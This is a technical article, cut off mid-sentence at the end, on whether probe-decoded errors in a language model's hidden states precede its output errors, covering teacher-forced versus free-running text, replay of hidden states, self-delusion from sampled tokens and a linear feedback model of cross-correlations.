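# Teacher-forced and free-running text in tests of whether a language model's internal errors precede its output errors

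## Testing whether internal errors come before output errors

At each position in a text, a language model takes in everything up to that point, called the prefix, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. In computing the probabilities, the model produces a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position at every layer. Researchers read hidden states with probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover some fact from them, such as which square a chess piece is on.

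In a lead-lag analysis, a researcher compares what a probe decodes with what the model outputs at each token to see which goes wrong first.

Suppose a model narrates a game in which a coin moves among three boxes, and it states where the coin is after each move: "The coin goes from box 1 to box 2. The coin is in box 2." The moves alone determine the coin's true location. After every token, a probe decodes the coin's box from the model's hidden state. At one step, the moves have put the coin in box 2, but the probe decodes box 3.

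### Why the order matters

Much of the interest in this question comes from monitoring. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) describes a concern about models that act in many steps, where a wrong value at step one enters the context of every later step while the text stays as fluent as before. A monitor on the hidden states would be useful if it detected the error before it showed in the text, but this is a demanding requirement. Goel and colleagues planted wrong values in chains of arithmetic, and their probes distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 (the chance that the probe scores a random corrupted case above a random clean one). The same probes were nearly useless for predicting which of the corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer.

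A monitor also has to detect errors better than is possible from the output alone. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a detector that already used output signals raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for another. On a second task, where output signals alone already gave close to the maximum AUROC, the gain was less than 0.005. Other results seem more promising. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on only the first reasoning step did 98% as well as a probe on the full trace.

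The order also bears on what kind of mistake the model made. It is an error of belief if the hidden state encodes box 3 and the false statement follows from it, and an error of expression if the hidden state encodes box 2 but the model writes "box 3". (Neither label implies a view about machine minds.) *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for errors of expression. On trials where a model had picked the wrong candidate, a probe in one condition still recovered the right one 74% of the time. But the two kinds of error do not exclude each other. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could decode both the answer the model was going to give and the true answer, even when these differed. So a probe for where the coin is and a probe for what the model will write measure different things, and only the first measures a world state.

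### When the probe is wrong and the hidden state is not

In lead-lag studies, researchers record a representation error at each position where the probe decodes a world state that differs from the true one. This mismatch is a probe error, and treating it as a representation error assumes that the probe accurately decodes the model's internal state, which probes often fail to do.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, trained probes to recover the contents of several beakers from instructions to pour, drain and mix. The probes correctly recovered the full contents of about 75% of individual beakers, but they got the whole set of beakers right in only 7.6% of cases for one language model and 14.3% for another. A lead-lag analysis that scored the whole set would therefore show an "internal error" nearly everywhere.

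Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, split the average loss of a probe into its sources:

$$H(p,q_\theta) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\theta)$$

The left side is the probe's cross-entropy loss. $H(T)$ is the uncertainty of the fact itself, $I(T;R)$ is the information that the representation carries about the fact, and the last term is the gap between the trained probe and an ideal decoder of the same representation. A high loss can mean that the representation lacks the fact or that the probe fits badly, and we cannot tell which from the loss alone. Zhu and Rudzicz were mainly concerned with probes that score well because they have learned the task themselves. In a lead-lag study, the concern with the last term is that a probe may score badly even though the representation carries the fact. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes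 that people commonly take poor probe performance to mean that the property is absent, whereas *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) allows that the probe may not be expressive enough.

Random probe misreadings alone can make internal errors appear to precede output errors. If a probe misreads 5% of positions, independently of everything else, the chance of at least one misreading among the ten hidden states before a given output error is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A researcher who looks back from each output error will therefore often find a preceding probe error, even if the model's hidden states are never wrong. The researcher can control for this by also looking back from correct outputs and comparing the rates.

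A probe may accurately decode information that the model never uses. Researchers usually check whether the model uses it by editing the model's internal state. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this check for Othello-GPT, a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The researcher leaves the transcript unchanged but alters the activations so that the probe decodes a board with one square changed, then looks at whether the predicted legal moves shift to fit the altered board. If they do, that is some evidence that the model uses the decoded board to predict moves.

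### Positions and lags

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state at that position. The model computes $h_t$ from tokens 1 to $t$ and uses it to produce $p_t$, the distribution for token $t+1$. The token $x_{t+1}$ comes from $p_t$, and $h_{t+1}$ is the first hidden state that depends on it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) indexes the training loss the same way, with tokens up to $t$ as the model's input and the loss computed for the token at $t+1$.

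A representation error at $t$ is a mismatch between what the probe decodes from $h_t$ and the true state of the world after $t$ tokens. An output error is indexed by the position of the token it concerns. The lag is the position of the output measurement minus the position of the hidden state. At lag 1, the hidden state is the one that produced the token, and at lag 0, it was computed with the token already in the input. A monitor could use a lead of lag 2 or more, where the hidden state went wrong at least one token before the error was due.

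The problem is that other conventions are just as defensible. A researcher could store each output error in the row of the hidden state that produced it. Suppose position 40 is the last word of "The coin is in box", position 41 is the number that follows, and the model writes "3" when the correct number is 2. The hidden state at position 40 produced the "3", so this convention would put the error in row 40.

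| Course of events | Output error stored at the token's position | Output error stored with the state that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads 3 at position 40, model then writes "3" | State 40, output 41: the state leads by one | State 40, output 40: a tie |
| Probe reads 2 at position 40, model writes "3" by an unlucky draw, probe reads 3 at position 41 | State 41, output 41: a tie | State 41, output 40: the output leads by one |

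Within each row the data are identical. A published lead of one token is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which position the researcher probed. Some papers state the position clearly. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics, specifies that it reads the state at the last token before the plus or minus sign the model wrote.

### Three measures of output error and two summaries

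A sampled error is an error in the token the model actually samples, so $y_{t+1} = 1$ if $x_{t+1}$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. Labeling these errors requires a task in which "wrong" has a definite meaning. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) chose chess because the moves determine the board exactly and a program can check whether any proposed move is legal.

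A probability error is the total probability on all the wrong tokens, whichever token is drawn: $q_{t+1} = \sum_{w \in W} p_t(w)$, where $W$ is the set of wrong tokens at that point. Suppose the correct token at position 40 is "2", and the model gives "3" a probability of 0.60, "2" a probability of 0.35 and "1" a probability of 0.05. The probability error is 0.65. If the program samples straight from this distribution, a sampled error occurs in 65% of runs, so the sampled error is a noisy, all-or-nothing version of the probability error. If the program always takes the most likely token, the sampled error occurs in every run, because "3" is the most likely token and it is wrong.

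Surprisal is $s_{t+1} = -\log p_t(x_{t+1})$, the negative log probability of the token that came next. It is the easiest of these to compute because it doesn't require deciding what counts as wrong, but that also makes it a poor stand-in for error. In the example, the false "3" has a surprisal of 0.51 nats (units of the natural logarithm), lower than the 1.05 nats of the true "2". Surprisal can also be high when the model makes no error. In a chess position that Toshniwal and colleagues use, a bishop has five legal destinations. A model that spread its probability evenly over those five would make no probability error, yet the move played would have a surprisal of 1.61 nats.

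The choice among these measures can determine whether hidden states seem to be ahead of the output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered yes every time, though half the conclusions were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions at an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" separated them at 0.89. Most of the gap between the probe and the model's answers therefore lay between the scores and the emitted word. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, make the same point with a constructed example. The hidden state holds a binary label $Z$ exactly, and the scores for the two classes are 0 and $Z-2$. The model always picks the class with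 score 0, so half its answers are wrong. But the other score always reveals $Z$, so no information about $Z$ is lost between the state and the scores.

Whichever output measure is used, internal errors can appear at more points in the text than output errors can. In the coin game, the probe can be wrong after any token, but only the numbers in the text can be false. If the hidden state goes wrong in the middle of a sentence, the model can't make an output error until the next number, so the internal error automatically comes first.

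Researchers usually condense the two series in one of two ways. The cross-correlation takes every position at once. With $e_t = 1$ for a representation error at $t$ and $o_t$ for whichever output measure is in use, it is

$$C(k) = \mathrm{corr}(e_t,\; o_{t+k})$$

for each lag $k$. A peak at $k \ge 2$ suggests that states go wrong first, and a peak at $k \le 0$ that outputs do. Runs of errors blur it. If the probe is wrong from position 40 to 45 and the tokens at 41 and 45 are false, this single episode contributes to every lag from −4 to 5.

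The average aligned on onset avoids some of this by using only the first token of each failure. For failures $i = 1, \dots, N$ with onsets $\tau_i$ it is

$$A(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{(i)}_{\tau_i + j}$$

the share of failures in which the probe was wrong $j$ positions from the onset. A lead appears as a rise above the usual error rate at $j \le -2$.

The test then depends on where we place the error's onset, which is hard to determine outside of games. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) restarted a model from many points along its failed solutions to mathematics problems and estimated its chance of still reaching the right answer from each. They defined the onset as the first step from which that chance never again exceeded 10%. This definition is sensible for a monitor but coarse for timing. Each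 step is at least 400 tokens long, so it can't reveal a lead of a few tokens, and the onset's position depends partly on text the model had not yet written. No single probe they tried located the step better than a rule based on the length of the solution.

### The same hidden state under two kinds of text

Both summaries take the text as given. It can come from the model or from somewhere else.

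In free-running generation, the model samples each token and then reads it as input for the next step. In teacher-forced scoring, the researcher runs the model over reference text, which the model did not write, and the next input is the reference token whatever the model predicted. The terms come from training neural networks on sequences. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) contrast the observed values that a network reads in training with its own predictions, which it reads when sampling. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) uses "free running" and "teacher forcing" for the same contrast in forecasting. A lead-lag analysis involves no training, so there the terms refer only to the source of the next input.

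*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* loosely calls its inputs teacher-forced. They are the model's own transcripts, replayed through the model to record the hidden states, so the text is still free-running and includes any errors the model made.

In the coin example, the coin is in box 2, but the probe at position 40 decodes box 3. The examples below show one plausible continuation with teacher-forced text and one with free-running text.

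| Position | Free running: token | Free running: probe | Teacher forcing: token | Teacher forcing: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | box | 3 | box | 3 |
| 41 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 42 | . | 3 | . | 2 |
| 43 | From | 3 | From | 2 |
| 44 | box | 3 | box | 2 |
| 45 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Up to position 40, the two runs have the same prefix, the same hidden state, and the same 0.65 probability on wrong numbers. In the free-running run, the model's false statement then becomes part of its input, the probe continues to decode box 3, and the next move starts from a box that does not hold the coin. Under teacher forcing, the correct number is supplied instead, and the wrong reading lasts for only one token. A one-token difference can also matter a good deal in practice. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) collects points in chess answers where swapping the two most likely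 tokens changes the model's final recommended move.

The free-running record contains two false statements and six representation errors, some before and some after the first false number. The teacher-forced record contains one representation error, followed by a high probability error, and no false statements. Can changing only the source of the text change which error comes first in the same model?

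## How a sampled token returns to the hidden states

The two coin runs first differ at position 41, where one has "3" and the other has "2". We can follow a single generation step through the model to see what that token can change.

The hidden state at position 40 gives the distribution $p_{40}$, and the program draws "3" from it. The model then looks up the embedding of "3" (it has one such vector for every token in its vocabulary) and feeds it into the first layer at position 41. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector it receives. In the operation called attention, it compares the query with the keys of all positions so far and mixes in their values, giving more weight to positions whose keys match better. The program stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the old tokens again at every step. From position 42 onwards, each layer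 compares its query with the key of the false "3". The "3" therefore affects each later state both directly and through the states in between.

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the sampled token as a narrow channel because it carries at most $\log_2 |V|$ bits for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. With 128,000 tokens that is about 17 bits, while a hidden state has thousands of numbers. The rest of the state at position 40 remains available through its keys and values, which stay in the cache. The computation at position 40 therefore reaches the state at position 41 through both the token and the cache, but only the route through the token is feedback.

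Through the cache, a layer can read only what earlier positions computed in the layers beneath it, and the top layer's output never enters the cache. How to interpret a probe result therefore depends on the layer where the hidden state goes wrong. An error that appears only in the top layer's output can affect later positions only through the token, but an error in a middle layer can reach later states through the cache even when the model writes the correct number.

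### The causal graph

Three equations describe a standard transformer that is running freely:

$$h_t = \phi(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad p_t = g(h_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = S(p_t,\, u_{t+1})$$

Here $\phi$ is the whole stack of layers, $g$ turns the top-layer state into probabilities, $S$ is the sampler and $u_{t+1}$ is the random noise for that draw. In the corresponding graph, arrows run from the prefix to the hidden state, then to the distribution, the token and the next prefix. The only arrow from the noise goes to the token. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) sets out a causal model of this form, in which the noise at each step is independent of the prompt and of the noise at every other step.

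*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) uses a random number between 0 and 1 as the noise. Suppose that in the coin example the sampler matches the probabilities at position 40 by returning "1" for numbers below 0.05, "2" for numbers from 0.05 to 0.40, and "3" above that. Then the same hidden state leads to the true statement if the number is 0.30 and the false one if it is 0.70. The random numbers are the only outside input after the prompt, so the prompt and the list of random numbers together determine the entire run. If the program always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), it uses no random numbers, and the prompt alone determines the run. The hidden state then completely determines each false token, so none can result from an unlucky draw.

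The choice of sampler affects what one particular run would have contained had its hidden state been different, but not averages over many runs. Chatzi and colleagues add separate noise to the log-probability of each token and take the token with the highest total. This produces the same distribution as sampling with a single random number, but they point out that two samplers with identical probabilities can still give different counterfactual text for the same run. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same type of sampler and infers the noise afterwards from the text.

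The sampler can also change the distribution before drawing from it. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their total probability to reach a threshold, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. A threshold of 0.9 would remove "1" from the coin example and raise the probability of "3" from 0.60 to 0.63. The probability error would be 0.65 under the model's own distribution and 0.63 under the one that produced the token. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two distributions can differ in practice, so the sampler has to report the one it drew from.

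Teacher forcing removes the arrow from the distribution to the next token, but the hidden state still depends on the prefix, and the distribution still depends on the hidden state. A researcher can still sample from the distribution to count output errors, but those errors can't cause later representation errors. If the model gives "3" a high probability at position 41 and the probe goes wrong at position 43, something other than that probability must explain the probe's error, such as an earlier error in the state, a confusing stretch of text, or chance.

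Under teacher forcing, a wrong hidden state still produces wrong probabilities, and a wrong middle-layer state can still affect later states through the cache. Teacher forcing also adds a causal link that free running lacks, from the coin's true location to the token, because whoever wrote "The coin is in box 2" presumably knew where the coin was.

### The same prefix gives the same state

Most lead-lag studies of free-running text save the generated text and run the model over it again in one pass to get the hidden states, instead of recording them during generation. This works because a hidden state in a standard transformer depends only on the prefix.

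The proof goes layer by layer. Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The input to the first layer, $h_t^{(0)}$, depends only on the token $x_t$ and its position. Attention reads no later positions, so each layer computes

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

The input to the first layer at each position is a function of the tokens up to that position. If the same is true of every state after layer $\ell-1$, then everything on the right-hand side is a function of $x_1,\dots,x_t$, and so is $h_t^{(\ell)}$. By induction, this is true of every layer. The formula contains no noise, no probabilities and no term for who chose the tokens. The result is also the same whether the program computes the positions one at a time, with a cache, or all at once. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that probabilities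 should likewise be identical, in principle, whether one program computes them during generation or another computes them afterwards.

Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, makes the same argument about the contents of the cache and reports a small check on Qwen3-4B. The model produced the same 24 tokens from a stored cache as it did after processing the text from scratch, and its raw next-token scores differed by at most 0.02.

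The replay reproduces the original hidden states only if the prefix is exactly the same. It has to include the original prompt, with any hidden instructions, and use the stored tokens. If a researcher saves the text as characters and tokenizes it again, some words may split into different tokens, and the hidden states will then be those of a different prefix.

#### Rounding

In practice the two sets of states agree only approximately. Computers round intermediate results, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can give slightly different results, and a single pass over the text adds numbers in a different order from step-by-step generation. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared generation with and without a cache on three open models. In one test, between 1.0% and 1.2% of tokens differed when the models computed in 16-bit numbers, and none did in 32-bit numbers.

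In their headline result, all 31,500 pairs of 16-bit runs ended in different texts, and the average KL divergence between the two output distributions was above 10. The average was only about 0.12 in the test that gave the 1% flip rate. The headline figure is probably larger because it compares runs after their texts already differ, so I would not read it as the size of the rounding error on identical text.

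The gap can be larger when one program generates the text and another records the states. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes this arrangement in reinforcement learning, where a fast engine such as vLLM generates the responses and a second implementation recomputes their probabilities. The two may round at different points, and some engines compress the cache to save memory. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared two such programs on the same sampled tokens with the same Qwen3-8B weights. The probabilities differed little on average, but for a few tokens the difference reached 1.0, the largest possible, and at some positions the most likely token changed. Compression can cause larger differences. When Zhang stored a cache in 8-bit numbers, only 16 of the next 32 tokens matched.

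Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and the two programs may also pick different subnetworks for the same token. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a remedy that records the choices made during generation and reuses them in the second pass.

In a lead-lag analysis, these rounding errors mostly cause problems when two tokens are almost equally likely. The tokens stay fixed during replay, so rounding can't change the text, as it can when a researcher generates it again. But if greedy decoding wrote "3" when "2" was almost as likely, the replay may rank "2" slightly higher, and "3" will then seem not to have been the model's most likely token. A researcher who saved the probabilities during generation can compare them with the replayed ones to find such cases.

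### Free running, replay and reference text

Given the same prefix, the model computes the same hidden state in free-running and teacher-forced text. The two can therefore differ only in which prefixes occur and what determined each token.

| | Who chose the tokens | Can an output error affect later states? | How the program computes the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free running | The model, by sampling | Yes | One token at a time |
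| Replay | The model, in an earlier run | Yes, and the saved text contains the effect | All positions in one pass |
| Scoring reference text | Another writer | No | All positions in one pass |

Replay is easy to mistake for teacher forcing because the computation looks similar. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) studied how hidden states move while two Llama models reason through problems in law, science, code and mathematics. Each model first wrote up to 512 tokens by greedy decoding. Anderson then ran what the paper calls a "teacher-forced forward pass" over the prompt and completion together and saved the top-layer state at each position.

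The name describes the second step accurately, but the text is still free-running, like the replayed transcripts in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. Anderson's data also contain no sampling noise, because the decoding was greedy, so they can't be used to separate the effect of a false token from that of the hidden state that produced it.

We can classify text by whether its next token would have been different if the model's output had been different. By this test, Anderson's completions are free-running text and the prompts are reference text, so one recording can contain both kinds. A conversation in which a person and a model take turns can also contain both. Text from another model counts as reference text, however similar the two models are.

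### Architectures with other feedback paths

The replay identity depends on the token being the only thing that passes from the top of the model back to the bottom. Wang and colleagues built a model in which this isn't so. At each generation step, the input combines the embedding $e_t$ of the new token with the top-layer state from the previous position:

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

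In this formula, $u_t$ is the input vector, not the sampling noise. The matrices $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token controls how much of each part of the old state gets through.

An ordinary pass over the saved tokens feeds in plain embeddings, so it computes different states. The prompt and tokens still determine the original states, but recovering them exactly requires repeating the generation one step at a time. Wang and colleagues approximate them with several passes over the whole text, each using the hidden vectors from the previous one. They tested this on four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens in length. After three passes, the keys differed from the originals by 1.17% and the values by 1.22%, and the most likely next token matched the original at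 99.88% of positions.

Most of that remaining difference seems to come from rounding. A single pass using the true hidden vectors, saved during generation, still produced keys that differed by 0.99% and values that differed by 0.95%. Four solutions are a small sample, but for those four the approximation was nearly as accurate as the numerical precision allowed.

Teacher forcing also removes only part of the feedback in a model like this. The researcher can replace a wrong token with the correct one, but the vector that produced the wrong probabilities still goes into the next input. To remove the feedback completely, the researcher would have to replace that vector too.

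*JEPA-Reasoner* goes to the opposite extreme. Liu, Chen and Woodruff (2026), in *JEPA-Reasoner*, split the work between a Reasoner, which produces a chain of hidden vectors, and a Talker, which turns them into text. The update rules are

$$r_t = f(r_{t-1}), \qquad x_t \sim g(r_t,\, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $r_t$ is the Reasoner's state. No generated token appears in the first equation, so a badly chosen word can't affect the reasoning. If a lead-lag analysis of this model found output errors followed by errors in $r_t$, the output errors could not be the cause. Feedback remains possible inside the Talker, since one version of it reads the tokens it has already written.

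The experiments provide only indirect support for this separation. Liu and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the input symbols in an artificial grammar with wrong ones. At the highest noise level, their model kept 73% of its noise-free accuracy on the fourth generated symbol, compared with 66% for an ordinary transformer, though the transformer did slightly better on the first symbol (69% against 66%). But the Reasoner reads the input, so this measures resistance to a corrupted prompt rather than to the model's own mistakes. In a more relevant demonstration, the Talker received the opening words of a sentence about Francis Bacon together with the Reasoner's vectors for a passage about Jean-Paul Sartre. Its text soon switched to Sartre, so at least in that example, the vectors influenced the text more than the opening words did.

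### Sampled tokens as false evidence

In a standard transformer, a sampled token can affect later hidden states, but that alone doesn't explain why a false "3" should make them worse. One reason lies in the training text. People who write "The coin is in box 3" have usually seen the coin or followed its moves, so their statements are good evidence of where it is, and a model that learns to predict such text learns to rely on them. When the model samples the statement itself, the statement adds no new information about the coin, but the model may process it in the same way.

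Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert was told. Before any choice, the model correctly gives each box a probability of one half. After "the expert opens box 1", it correctly predicts a prize.

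Now let the model choose. It picks box 1 at random and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is still one half. Writing $\theta$ for the location of the prize and $a$ for the choice, the model computes

$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

when it should use $P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that something other than $\theta$ set the choice, so the choice says nothing about $\theta$. The error arises because $\theta$ is a hidden confounder: in the training data it influenced both the choice and the result, and the model can't observe it.

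A standard transformer has trouble avoiding this because of the replay identity: after the same prefix, it computes the same state whether it sampled the last token or a person typed it. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a token and its self-generated version as two different symbols, which would turn the 8 possible histories of three binary tokens into 64. Chat models partly do this, since their prompts mark who is speaking. Ortega and colleagues also propose training in which the model acts and an expert then supplies the action that would have been right.

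A simulation illustrates how the delusion can build up over time. The model learned from an expert who picked the best of five slot machines 60% of the time, then chose among the machines itself for 20 rounds. In three runs, the model treated its own choices as evidence, so each choice made the same choice more likely next time. It settled on a wrong machine in two of those runs. In three other runs, it learned only from the payouts and mostly chose the best machine by the end. Three runs of each kind are only enough for an illustration.

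Ortega and colleagues also show that there is no delusion when the sequence has no hidden confounder, because the two formulas then agree. The difference is small when the observations reveal almost everything about the hidden variable. The coin game seems to fit here, because the moves determine the coin's location. A model that tracked the moves perfectly would learn nothing from a true or false statement about the location.

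Real models, however, track the coin imperfectly. Suppose the probabilities at position 40 reflect what the hidden state encodes about the coin: 60% for box 3, 35% for box 2 and 5% for box 1. If the model samples "3" and then reads it back, the probability of box 3 should rise to 100% if narrators in the training text are never wrong, and to above 99% if they are wrong one time in fifty. The sampled token adds no information about the coin, but it turns a weak internal error into a firm one. If the reference text supplies "2" instead, the same calculation raises box 2 from 35% to about 98%, and this update is justified because the writer knew where the coin was. This example goes beyond the argument about confounders, since the location is hidden only by the model's own poor tracking. It also assumes that the model updates like an ideal statistician, and how far real models do so is an empirical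 question.

The hidden variable can also be something other than the coin's location, such as the writer's reliability. Ortega and colleagues include the writer's intentions and emotional state among the things a language model can't observe. A false statement that contradicts the moves is evidence that the narrator is careless and likely to make more mistakes. After sampling one false number by chance, a model could assign more probability to false numbers later, while its hidden state still encodes the correct box. A probe for the coin's location would find no error between the first false statement and the second, even though the first helped cause the second.

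## How free-running text biases the estimate

In free-running text, a wrong hidden state makes a false token more likely, and the false token can then make later hidden states worse. A cross-correlation mixes the two effects. A small linear model illustrates how they combine, though none of its numbers come from a language model.

### A linear model with feedback

Let $s_t$ be the size of the representation error at position $t$, $q_t$ the probability error of the distribution computed there, and $y_t$ the sampled error in the token drawn from that distribution. Each is a deviation from its own average, so it can be negative. The model is

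$$s_{t+1} = a\,s_t + b\,y_t + u_t, \qquad q_t = c\,s_t + r_t, \qquad y_t = q_t + e_t$$

The coefficient $a$ is the share of a state error that carries over to the next position other than through the token, $b$ is the strength of the feedback, and $c$ is the strength of the state's effect on the output. The three noise terms are independent of each other and across positions. The term $u_t$ represents new errors in the state, $r_t$ represents causes of output error that the probe misses, and $e_t$ represents randomness in sampling.

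Each $y_t$ is in the same row as the state that produced it, but the token is at position $t+1$. In the position convention, an output error in the same row as the state is therefore at lag 1, and one in the row before the state is at lag 0.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives

$$s_{t+1} = \varphi s_t + b(r_t + e_t) + u_t, \qquad \varphi = a + bc$$

If $\varphi$ lies between −1 and 1, the errors settle to a constant variance $V$, which must satisfy

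$$V = \frac{b^2(\mathrm{var}\,r + \mathrm{var}\,e) + \mathrm{var}\,u}{1-\varphi^2}$$

Now take the covariance with the state ahead by $k$ tokens. After $k$ steps, $\varphi^k s_t$ remains of the original state error, and everything else in $s_{t+k}$ is noise that arrived later and has no correlation with $s_t$. The output adds a factor of $c$ and more late noise, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,\, y_{t+k}) = c\,\varphi^k V$$

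With the output ahead there is one more path. The sampled error $y_t$ contains $r_t + e_t$, and the same noise enters $s_{t+1}$ with weight $b$, then shrinks by $\varphi$ at each later step. For $k \ge 1$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_t,\, s_{t+k}) = c\,\varphi^k V + b\,\varphi^{k-1}(\mathrm{var}\,r + \mathrm{var}\,e)$$

The first term is the same whether the internal error or the output error comes first. The second term appears only when the output error comes first, and it is positive whenever false tokens make later states worse and some of the output error is noise.

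Real sampled errors are 0 or 1, so the size of $e_t$ depends on $q_t$ and the two aren't strictly independent. The covariances still hold, because they only require the noises to be uncorrelated, and a fair draw matches its probability on average. Random measurement error in the probe lowers all the correlations by the same factor, so it doesn't move the peak either.

### Worked numbers

If $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.4$, $c = 0.5$, $\mathrm{var}\,u = \mathrm{var}\,e = 1$ and $\mathrm{var}\,r = 0$, then $\varphi = 0.8$, $V$ is about 3.22, and the variance of $y$ is about 1.81. The second column gives the correlations recalculated without the feedback.

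| Which error is ahead | Feedback, $b = 0.4$ | No feedback, $b = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| State, by two tokens | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| State, by one token | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Neither (same row) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Output, by one token | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Output, by two tokens | 0.56 | 0.19 |

With feedback, about 86% of the variance in this model's representation error originates inside the state. At each step the state receives new variance of 1.16, of which 1.00 is its own noise and 0.16 comes from unlucky draws. Yet the correlation peaks with the output one token ahead of the state, so a researcher would conclude that output errors come first.

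A general identity helps to explain this. *Vector Autoregression in Cryptocurrency Markets* (2023), which studies lagged correlations between coin prices, writes it as $\Gamma(1) = A\,\Gamma(0)$, where $\Gamma(0)$ holds the covariances at the same time, $\Gamma(1)$ those one step apart, and $A$ the causal coefficients. A lagged covariance therefore always mixes causal influence with whatever the variables already shared. In the linear model, one entry of this identity is

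$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_t,\, s_{t+1}) = a\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,\, y_t) + b\,\mathrm{Var}(y_t)$$

The first term comes from the original state error, which helped produce the false token and is still present one step later. The second comes from the token itself. The first term accounts for 0.40 of the 0.70 correlation and the second for 0.30, so more than half of the "output first" correlation does not come from feedback.

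Comparing the two formulas also shows how much feedback it takes to move the peak. The output-first correlation exceeds the same-row one when

$$b\,(1+a)\,(\mathrm{var}\,r + \mathrm{var}\,e) > c\;\mathrm{var}\,u$$

With the other numbers unchanged, the peak moves to a different row only if $b$ exceeds about 0.31. Weaker feedback doesn't move the peak but still makes the curve lopsided. Finding out whether real models exceed such a threshold requires estimates of their feedback, which the linear model can't supply.

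Without feedback the curve is symmetric, even though the state drives the output and the output has no effect on the state. This happens because state errors last. The state at position 40 resembles the states at both 39 and 41, so the token it produces correlates equally with each of them. A symmetric curve is therefore what we should expect from a purely one-way influence in this model. (Real reference text also has biases of its own, which setting $b = 0$ leaves out.)

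### Common rules for choosing a leader

Lead-lag analysis has several rules for deciding from such a curve which series leads. *High Frequency Lead/lag Relationships* (2011), a study of financial markets, describes one that takes the lag with the largest absolute correlation, but prefers to compare the positive lags with the negative ones. *Lead-lag detection and network clustering for multivariate time series* (2022) includes a simpler measure, the difference between the correlations at lags of one step in each direction. In the worked example, all three rules would identify the output as the leader, the last by 0.70 to 0.53.

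Psychologists have used similar reasoning. *A Cross-Lagged Panel Analysis of Psychometric Intelligence and Achievement* explains that if intelligence causes achievement, earlier intelligence should correlate more strongly with later achievement than earlier achievement does with later intelligence. This rule fails in the linear model even without feedback, because both correlations are 0.32 although the state causes the output error.

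The one-step difference also depends on which row holds the output error. If the error is stored at the token's own position, "state ahead by one" becomes the same-row correlation of 0.67 and "output ahead by one" becomes the two-token correlation of 0.56, so the result changes to "state first".

*Optimal testing in linear models with implications for causal inference* (2024) simulates a harder case, in which two variables affect each other after different delays and the strength of each effect changes sign over time. It concludes that using the cross-correlation to find the delays "does not make sense" in this case. The alternative measure it proposes recovers the simulated delays, but the measure also detects longer delays, which are indirect paths around the loop reported as if they were separate influences. For example, it reports that one variable affects itself after five steps, although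 the only route runs through the other variable.

### Using probability errors

The asymmetry in the worked example comes entirely from the luck of the draw, so an obvious response is to correlate the state with the probability error $q$ and ignore which token the program drew. The covariance with the output ahead is then

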